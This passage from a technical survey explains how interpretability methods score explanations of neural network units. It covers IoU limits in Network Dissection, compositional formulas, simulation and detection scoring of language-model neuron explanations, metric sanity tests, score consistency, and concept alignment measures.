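IoU has a ceiling that depends on how common the concept is. Let the mask cover a share m of the scored pixels and the concept a share c. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union can't be smaller than the larger, so:

IoU ≤ min(m, c) / max(m, c)

If the mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels, a concept that covers 12.5% of them can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, which is the cut-off. No concept that large or larger can exceed the cut-off, even if the whole mask lies on it. Concepts that cover 0.02% or less can't exceed it either. The table shows the maximum IoU for several concepts, and how much of the mask must lie on each one for an IoU of exactly 0.04.

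| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.02 | out of reach |

A single cut-off is therefore lenient for rare concepts and impossible to reach for very common ones. Colours are affected most, because eleven colour names divide up all the pixels and the average colour covers 9% of them. The limit is slightly inexact, because the threshold applies to the activation maps before enlargement and to all images, so a mask may cover somewhat more or less than 0.5% of the scored pixels.

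The limit also depends on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried keeping up to 4% of a unit's activations and found that looser thresholds replaced specific labels with general ones. For example, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both became units for "brown". They took this as a sign that the units respond weakly to brown things in general, but part of the shift is arithmetic, because with a mask of 4% even a concept that covers every pixel can reach an IoU of 0.04. The 2020 version kept the top 1% of activations, which raises the limit from 12.5% to 25%.

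### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check their labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units for an earlier study. The check covered only units for which raters had accepted a human description.

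| Layer | Units checked | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are best in the last layer, where objects are common, and worst in the first, where Broden has few words for simple patterns. Even in conv5, only 39% of the labels for texture units satisfied the raters, compared with 96% of the human descriptions. Raters also saw only the regions that activated a unit most, so a label could satisfy them and still be wrong about most of what activates the unit. Top-image measures, which Gale and colleagues criticised, share this weakness.

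The labels also vary with training in ways that make sense, which is another reason to take them seriously. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

### The rotation experiment

An earlier study by Szegedy and colleagues found no difference in interpretability between single units in high layers and random combinations of them. If this were true, labelling units would make little sense, because a random combination would be just as interpretable. The random rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors in AlexNet's conv5 tested this idea, and the result contradicts it. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

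A following layer can undo the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated activations. They retrained the later layers from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation.

In the experiment, labelled concepts lined up with a network's single units far more often than with random directions. Batch normalisation can have an effect similar to a rotation. It considerably reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

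The experiment doesn't prove that units are the best directions to examine, because it used random rotations rather than searching for better directions. It also doesn't prove that the network uses its detectors, because the later layers were either adjusted to undo the rotation or trained afresh, and it didn't test the effect of removing a concept. An ablation control by Zhou and colleagues in 2018 gives better evidence of use. Removing single units harmed performance on particular classes more than removing random directions did.

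### Low scores and unmatched concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls Network Dissection "impressive in its story but not in its details". The best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and Bau and colleagues gave no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04. He adds that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units pass this cut-off, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while 37 units match "airplane".

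Low IoU values can understate how well a unit matches a concept. For a concept that covers 1.7% of the pixels, 0.30 is the highest possible score, and it doesn't mean that the unit is right 30% of the time. A randomly scattered mask would have a precision equal to the concept's share of the pixels, so the table implies that a unit needs at least eight times as much overlap as a random mask to pass. But a unit can pass and still be a poor detector, since 8% precision is enough for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels.

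An aeroplane unit in the 2020 study had an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, although aeroplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit's activation exceeded the threshold for 85.6% of aeroplane images and 14.4% of all others, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an aeroplane.

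The share of units that pass is hard to judge from the published ratios, which divide the number of distinct concepts by the number of units, so 37 aeroplane units count only once. Some concepts match no unit, but there is no obvious reason for a network that recognises places to have a separate unit for each of the 1,197 concepts. Several units may also represent a concept jointly, which Network Dissection can't detect because it scores one unit at a time.

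A more basic problem is that some concepts are missing from the list, as Bau and colleagues themselves warned. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. They also point out that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to pass the threshold.

### Combining concepts

A short list of concepts can describe more units if the concepts can be combined. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one concept, and repeats. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

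For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most sports grounds. Another unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images show that it responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

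Longer formulas have a built-in advantage, though. Adding a concept to a formula with OR adds some pixels inside the mask and some outside it, and the IoU rises if the ratio of new inside pixels to new outside pixels is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, one new pixel inside the mask makes up for almost 20 outside it, so even a loosely related concept can raise the score.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a score without this bias:

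detection accuracy = images where the mask overlaps the explanation / images that contain the explanation

If 200 images contain a sports ground and the unit's mask overlaps it in 90 of them, detection accuracy is 0.45, however much of each ground the mask covers. Three-concept formulas scored higher than single labels on IoU for 99.8% of the units in a ResNet-18, but the single label scored higher on detection accuracy for 56% of those units, and for between 38% and 56% of units in three other networks.

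Detection accuracy is a kind of recall, so it ignores false alarms. A unit that was active everywhere would get a perfect score for every concept. Detection accuracy is therefore a useful check on IoU but a poor replacement for it. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the formulas with the highest IoU, about 86% of the units ended up with a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the network's accuracy.

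The standard search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds it under the usual restrictions. On three networks with Broden's overlapping labels, the standard search had missed it for 9%, 23% and 39% of the units. The best formulas improved the scores only slightly, for example raising the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 for the affected ResNet units. A formula's wording can matter more than its score. The standard search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such images, so it provides no evidence for this reading. An equally good formula applies the exclusion only to flowers.

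All these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides each unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each. IoU is not comparable across the ranges, because larger masks overlap more with concepts by chance. If a mask and an unrelated concept each cover half the pixels, their expected IoU is 0.33. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.219 for the lowest of five ranges and 0.070 for the highest, although the formulas for the lowest range are often uninformative defaults.

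### From overlap to function

Freiesleben's most serious objection is that overlap does not show what role a unit plays in the network's predictions. He says that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in those predictions. IoU addresses only the first condition. He is also unimpressed by the ablations, in which removing one unit reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and he expects removing all 37 aeroplane units would do little harm.

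Overlap carries some information about a unit's function. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which of 365 place classes would be harmed most by removing the unit. It was right for 39% of the units in networks it had not seen. Uniform random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, though some classes may be the most harmed for many units, which would make them easier to guess.

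In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 and tested how well it could distinguish each kind of place from the rest, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
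| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 kinds of place, removing the top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Accuracy on each kind of place therefore depends mostly on a small group of units. But the researchers chose these groups by importance, not by label, so the result doesn't show that the network uses a unit labelled "snow" to recognise snow.

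Their experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches is a more direct test, because they chose its units by IoU. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees or the sky. Overlap did predict function in this network, but nearly half the tree area survived, so other units must also help to produce trees. The result may not carry over to classifiers, where units respond to an image instead of creating it.

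### Beyond fixed label sets

The 2020 study had already replaced Broden's hand-drawn labels with those of a segmentation model, a network that outlines and names things in images. The model can label any number of new images, including generated ones, but it makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels was only 23.4% for objects, and it could still name only a fixed set of things.

Newer segmentation models accept any word. In the open-vocabulary method of La Rosa and Gilpin, the user types a list of concepts, a model marks them in the images, and the usual search finds the best formula. On images that also had human labels, the model's labels gave an IoU about as high as the human labels did, or higher, except for the lowest activations. But the two approaches often produced different explanations. For the highest range of activations, they agreed on only 56% of the concepts, though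 some of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player".

The advantage of open-vocabulary explanations is larger where no suitable human labels exist. For a network that identifies bird species, human labels from a general dataset produced explanations such as "pool table". In a study with 100 participants, these explanations scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.30 for the open-vocabulary ones. Users can also add missing words. One unit matched "trade name" and similar labels until La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts for shops and shop windows, which raised its IoU. The search only uses added words that improve the score, but a longer list makes an accidental match more likely.

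Every version of the method still needs masks. According to *CoSy* (2024), a study of written explanations, both Network Dissection and compositional explanations mainly suit convolutional units. However, Mu and Andreas adapted their compositional explanations to a language network by using the words and parts of speech in a pair of sentences as concepts, with one label per pair instead of one per pixel. Other methods use large pretrained models to describe a unit in free text, without a mask for each concept. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that these methods don't measure whether the activations and the concept occur in the same place.

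## Scores for written explanations of units

A free-text description such as "fires on pets" comes without labels, so researchers need a way to decide which inputs it covers before they can check it against the unit's activations. They have used human raters, language models that predict activations or sort texts, and image generators that draw what the text describes.

### Top inputs and predicted activations

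The simplest method is to show raters the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits, as Bau and colleagues did with Network Dissection's labels. This measures the description's precision at a very high activation threshold, so it can miss that a description is too broad. If a unit's top 15 images are all cats and dogs, raters will accept "animals" as well as "pets", because they never see the bears and flamingos that leave the unit inactive.

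Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 both write and score explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method, usually called simulation scoring, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts together with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or a piece of one) and writes a short explanation.
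2. GPT-4 then reads the explanation and other excerpts without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose the words of "The cat chased my hamster" give a neuron activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. GPT-4 predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the explanation "cats". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.88, although the explanation doesn't account for the activation on "hamster".

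According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the dataset covers 307,200 neurons. Most explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neurons' activations on them.

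In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covers and put each in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it.

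The average F1 was only 0.56. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered (a recall of 0.64), and the explanations covered only half of the text on which the neurons fired (a precision of 0.50). Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher original score did not help pick out the more accurate explanations.

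An explanation can get a high score and still have a low F1 because of how Bills and colleagues chose their excerpts. According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one in 10,000 excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though the neuron fires on only one of the two years.

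In defence of the original score, OpenAI claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. The F1 test is also stricter, because it counts even the faintest positive activation as firing. But a reader who sees the explanation "days of the week" will probably expect the neuron to fire on the word "Thursday".

### Sorting texts and generating images

SAE latents are inactive on almost all inputs, so the most important thing to know about a latent is when it is active at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In its detection test, a language model reads the explanation and a set of short texts, and judges which texts activate the latent. In its fuzzing test, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges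 whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

Two other tests don't require the model to answer questions. One measures whether giving a language model the explanation improves its predictions of activating texts more than its predictions of other texts. The other converts the explanation and the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures whether the explanation is closer to the activating texts than to the others.

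These tests are much cheaper than predicting an activation for every token, so researchers can include weak activations as well as strong ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues also found that the choice of examples affects the explanations. A model given only a latent's top examples tends to write a specific explanation that fits them and misses the rest. If the examples come evenly from all levels of activation, the explanation can become too broad to mean much.

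A detection score still depends on the share of test texts that activate the latent. Suppose an explanation covers every text that activates a latent and 1% of the others. If half the test texts activate the latent, a judge who follows the explanation will be right 99.5% of the time. But Paulo and colleagues report that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. At a rate of one in 10,000, only about 1% of the texts the explanation covers would activate the latent.

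*CoSy* creates new inputs instead of sorting existing ones. It uses a text-to-image model to generate images from the explanation, then compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is the AUC, the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does. The other is the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on generated images minus the average on control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

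As a check, the researchers scored output neurons of four image classifiers, where the correct explanation is the class name. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three methods of writing explanations for hidden units in six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which choose from lists of words or labels, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes free text, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance. But MILAN often produces explanations such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to depict with an image generator. INVERT also has an advantage because it picks the label with the highest AUC.

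Scores based on generated images don't penalise explanations that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, every picture of a dog will activate it, so "dog" can score as well as "pet". Ratings of top inputs have the opposite problem, since they don't penalise explanations that are too broad.

### Two lists and one metric

In the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, every score has the form s(a, c), where a lists the unit's activations, c lists the presence of the concept in each input, and s is the metric. An entry in c can be, for example, the share of raters who saw the concept in that input, or the activation that GPT-4 predicted for it. The framework covers 19 earlier methods, including the five in the table.

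| Method | Source of the concept list | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of top inputs | Human raters | Precision |
| Network Dissection | Labelled pixels | IoU |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4's predictions | Correlation on top and random excerpts |
| Huang and colleagues | Sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote or judged | F1 |
| *CoSy* | Prompts for the image generator | AUC and mean activation difference |

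This lets researchers test the metrics separately from the choice of labels. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires on the first three, so its list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. They compare this list with four possible explanations. The table uses the terms "precision" and "recall" in place of theirs.

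| Explanation | Concept list | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", the correct explanation, and recall gives "dog" and "cat" that same perfect score. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

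### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any metric should pass. Both start with the labels of a concept that describes the unit well.

- In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The altered labels represent an explanation that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. If k of n inputs have the concept, each of the others gets a label with probability k/(n − k). The altered labels represent an explanation that is too broad.

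In both cases the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled the metrics to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. They did this for real units from vision and language models and for ideal units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% in all four columns of the table below, shown with the names again translated.

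| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | | |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| **Fail** | | | | |
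| Precision, as in top-input ratings | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| AUC, with concept labels as the truth | 52.8% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC, with the unit's firing as the truth | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 60% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Spearman's correlation | 64.1% | 67.2% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
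| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

Cosine similarity resembles correlation, but it doesn't subtract the averages first, so a constant background activation changes the score. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Of the other five metrics, three failed and two were borderline.

Precision fails the extra-labels test because adding labels can't reduce the share of a unit's active inputs that have the concept. Recall fails when labels are deleted at random because, on average, this doesn't change the share of labelled inputs on which the unit fires. An ideal unit's recall stays at 1, and a real unit's recall falls only by chance, in about half of cases.

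Accuracy and AUC fail because of rare concepts. Both scores rise with the number of inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, which doesn't affect F1 or IoU. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs, and an ideal unit fires on exactly those ten. If five of the ten labels are removed, the unit and the labels still agree on 9,995 inputs. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, and AUC, with the labels as the truth, falls to 0.9997. Both drops are too small to count. F1 falls to 0.67, IoU to 0.50 and correlation to 0.71. If the concept were present in 4,000 inputs, removing half the labels would lower accuracy to 0.80 and AUC to 0.88.

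Correlation passes on a normal sample but fails when half of the inputs come from the top activations, because it then behaves much like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. Suppose the explanation for the "pets" neuron is "animals", and 1% of images show an animal other than a pet. The top 25 images all fit the explanation, and there is a 78% chance that none of the random 25 shows such an animal. In that case, the score can't distinguish "animals" from "pets".

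Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found, but it explains only part of them. Overly broad explanations would lower recall, but precision was even lower, at 0.50, so the neurons must also have fired on a lot of text that their explanations didn't cover. Top-heavy sampling can hide that firing too, because weaker activations never appear among the top excerpts, and in the random ones they may be too small to affect the correlation much.

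Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories that include the correct concept, which may be closer to the mistakes in real explanations than random deletions and additions are. They stress that passing the tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient.

### Units with known functions

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose function is known, mostly output neurons of classifiers. They scored every unit with every explanation on a list, then used AUPRC to measure how well the scores ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair outranked every incorrect one, and random scores would get about 0.

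| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.80 |
| AUC, with the unit's firing as the truth | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 0.66 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.09 |

The best metrics here had all passed the earlier tests, but recall, which failed the missing-labels test, did almost as well as F1. The likely advantage of correlation over F1 is that it uses the raw activations, whereas F1 needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit. The drop from 0.88 to 0.66 for top-heavy sampling is more striking, because only the choice of inputs changed, not the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on this ranking, because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

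### How much the pipeline matters

Even a good metric needs labels, which for language models usually come from another language model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores change when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They scored about 250 latents at a time from SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations, but kept the model that judged the explanations the same.

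For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

intraclass correlation = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor, and values above 0.75 as good. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when there is no consistency. The table lists the results for Pythia first and Apertus second. Purity, a fourth score, measures whether a latent's highest activations are on texts that a judge model classifies as examples of the concept.

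| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording the explanations made little difference except in fuzzing. Drawing new examples from the same texts made a large difference, although ideally it would make none. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random selections would, or less.

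Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different corpora, even though the scores of individual latents moved up and down. An average over hundreds of latents can therefore be stable even if the same test is useless for choosing which latents to study. The explanations also stayed similar in meaning when the scores changed a lot, so checking their similarity would not detect these changes.

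SAE design mattered much less than these procedural choices. It accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score, while the random draw alone accounted for 59% in simulation on Pythia. A small difference in score between SAEs from different papers may therefore come from the scoring procedure.

Low consistency doesn't always mean that a score is flawed. A latent that responds to computer code should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the latents differ, since modest noise can change the ranking of latents that are about equally easy to explain. The study measures only consistency, and a perfectly consistent score could still measure the wrong thing.

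### Human ratings beyond the top inputs

Human raters can avoid the bias of top inputs if they also label ordinary ones, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that labelling 50,000 images for a single explanation costs about $600. A small random sample is a poor substitute. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, 180 random images have an 84% chance of including none, and then the correlation can't be calculated.

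Their solution is to sample the most informative images more often. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text, gives a first estimate of which images contain the concept. The researchers then favour images that are likely to contribute most to the correlation. They correct for this when they calculate the score, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts for a tenth as much. One fifth of the sampling remains uniform, so every image has some chance of being chosen.

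The raters also get about 23% of their judgements wrong, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard. A rater with this error rate will correctly mark about 8 of those 10, but will also mark about 228 of the other 990, so 97% of the marked images will have no lizard.

To correct for this, the researchers apply Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is. With a prior of 5%, if two of three raters say that a lizard is present, the probability rises only to 15%:

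odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.77 / 0.23)² × (0.23 / 0.77) ≈ 0.18

A majority vote would have counted the image as a lizard. If all three raters agree, the probability is 66%. The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP's estimate.

Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five methods of writing explanations for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 180 images and three raters per image. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Two recent methods that rely on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most and produce overly specific explanations.

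The ranking is less certain than the low scores, because SigLIP supplied both the labels that the tested version of Linear Explanations learns from and the prior for the main results. When the researchers used the same prior for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant in either network.

### Predicting activations and understanding units

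Most of these scores are based on the assumption that someone who can predict when a unit fires understands it. OpenAI's announcement includes an example that casts doubt on this. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be part of a sentence counter. The explanation "fires on full stops" would predict the neuron's activity perfectly in both cases without showing which is true. It may also fail on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism that produces it.

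Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations identify the neurons that a model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". The researchers overwrote some of the neurons with their values from a prompt about a different country. If those neurons carry the location, the answer should change to the other country's capital. The researchers chose the neurons by their explanations, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts.

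Neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, and had more effect only for numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the total. These neurons had an advantage because the researchers chose them using the test prompts. Still, the result suggests that activations can reveal a good deal about function that GPT-4's explanations failed to capture. The effect also required changing hundreds of neurons at once, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

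Some units are easier to understand through their effects. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. They found no simple description of the inputs that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such latents they propose an intervention score. The model writes text with and without an artificial change to the latent, and a second model estimates how probable the explanation is after reading each text:

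intervention score = average of [log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

If the change raises the probability of "words about reputation" from 0.001 to 0.02, the score is ln 20, or about 3. Scores are comparable only for interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to explain. The intervention score identified latents that the input-based tests had missed. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that an ideal account of a unit would cover both its inputs and its effects.

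A person may also interpret a high-scoring explanation differently from the model used to score it. Huang and colleagues quote the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, since people need training to interpret restricted English anyway.

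## Concept alignment scores for sets of features

Scores for single units can't show whether a set of features covers the concepts people care about or represents each one separately. Both are important for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "yellow beak" and "striped wing", and then predict the answer from that list alone. An expert can improve the answer by correcting a wrong concept, but this works reliably only if the "yellow beak" feature carries no hidden information about the wing.

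### Clusters that share a label

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced a type of bottleneck model that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. To evaluate these vectors, they proposed the Concept Alignment Score, which measures whether inputs with similar vectors for a concept also have the same label for it. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors without seeing the labels, and each grouping gets a homogeneity score:

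homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

H(label) is the entropy of the labels, meaning the uncertainty about whether an input has the concept. H(label | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the input's cluster. The Concept Alignment Score averages homogeneity over all the concepts and over many cluster counts, from two up to the number of inputs.

If four of eight birds have yellow beaks and the other four have black beaks, H(label) is 1 bit. If one cluster contains three yellow beaks and one black beak, and the other contains the reverse, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so homogeneity is 0.19. If the clusters separate the colors perfectly, homogeneity is 1.

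Using many clusters raises the score, because a cluster with only one input is always homogeneous. If a concept is present in half the inputs, random clusters of two inputs have an average homogeneity of about 0.5. A Concept Alignment Score is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline. The score also does not measure surplus information, so the clusters for a "yellow beak" vector can be perfectly homogeneous even if the vector also encodes the wing pattern.

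### Information about other concepts

Surplus information is the subject of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. They call a representation impure if it predicts other concepts better or worse than the concept's true label would. Their oracle impurity score compares two tables of AUC values. For the first table, small neural networks try to predict every concept from each concept's learned representation. For the second, they do the same from each concept's true labels. With k concepts, the score is:

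oracle impurity = (2/k) × √(sum of squared differences between the tables)

Suppose a model has two independent concepts, "striped" and "large", so the true label of one predicts the other only at chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If the learned "striped" feature predicts "large" with an AUC of 0.8 and everything else matches the labels, the score is (2/2) × 0.3 = 0.3. If large birds really were striped more often, so that the labels also gave an AUC of 0.8, the score would be 0, because the model is not penalised for a correlation that exists in the world.

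Information about a concept can also be spread thinly over many features. The niche impurity score excludes the features that correlate with a concept above some threshold, and measures how well the remaining features together predict that concept. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and thresholds. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining features together predict the concepts little better than chance.

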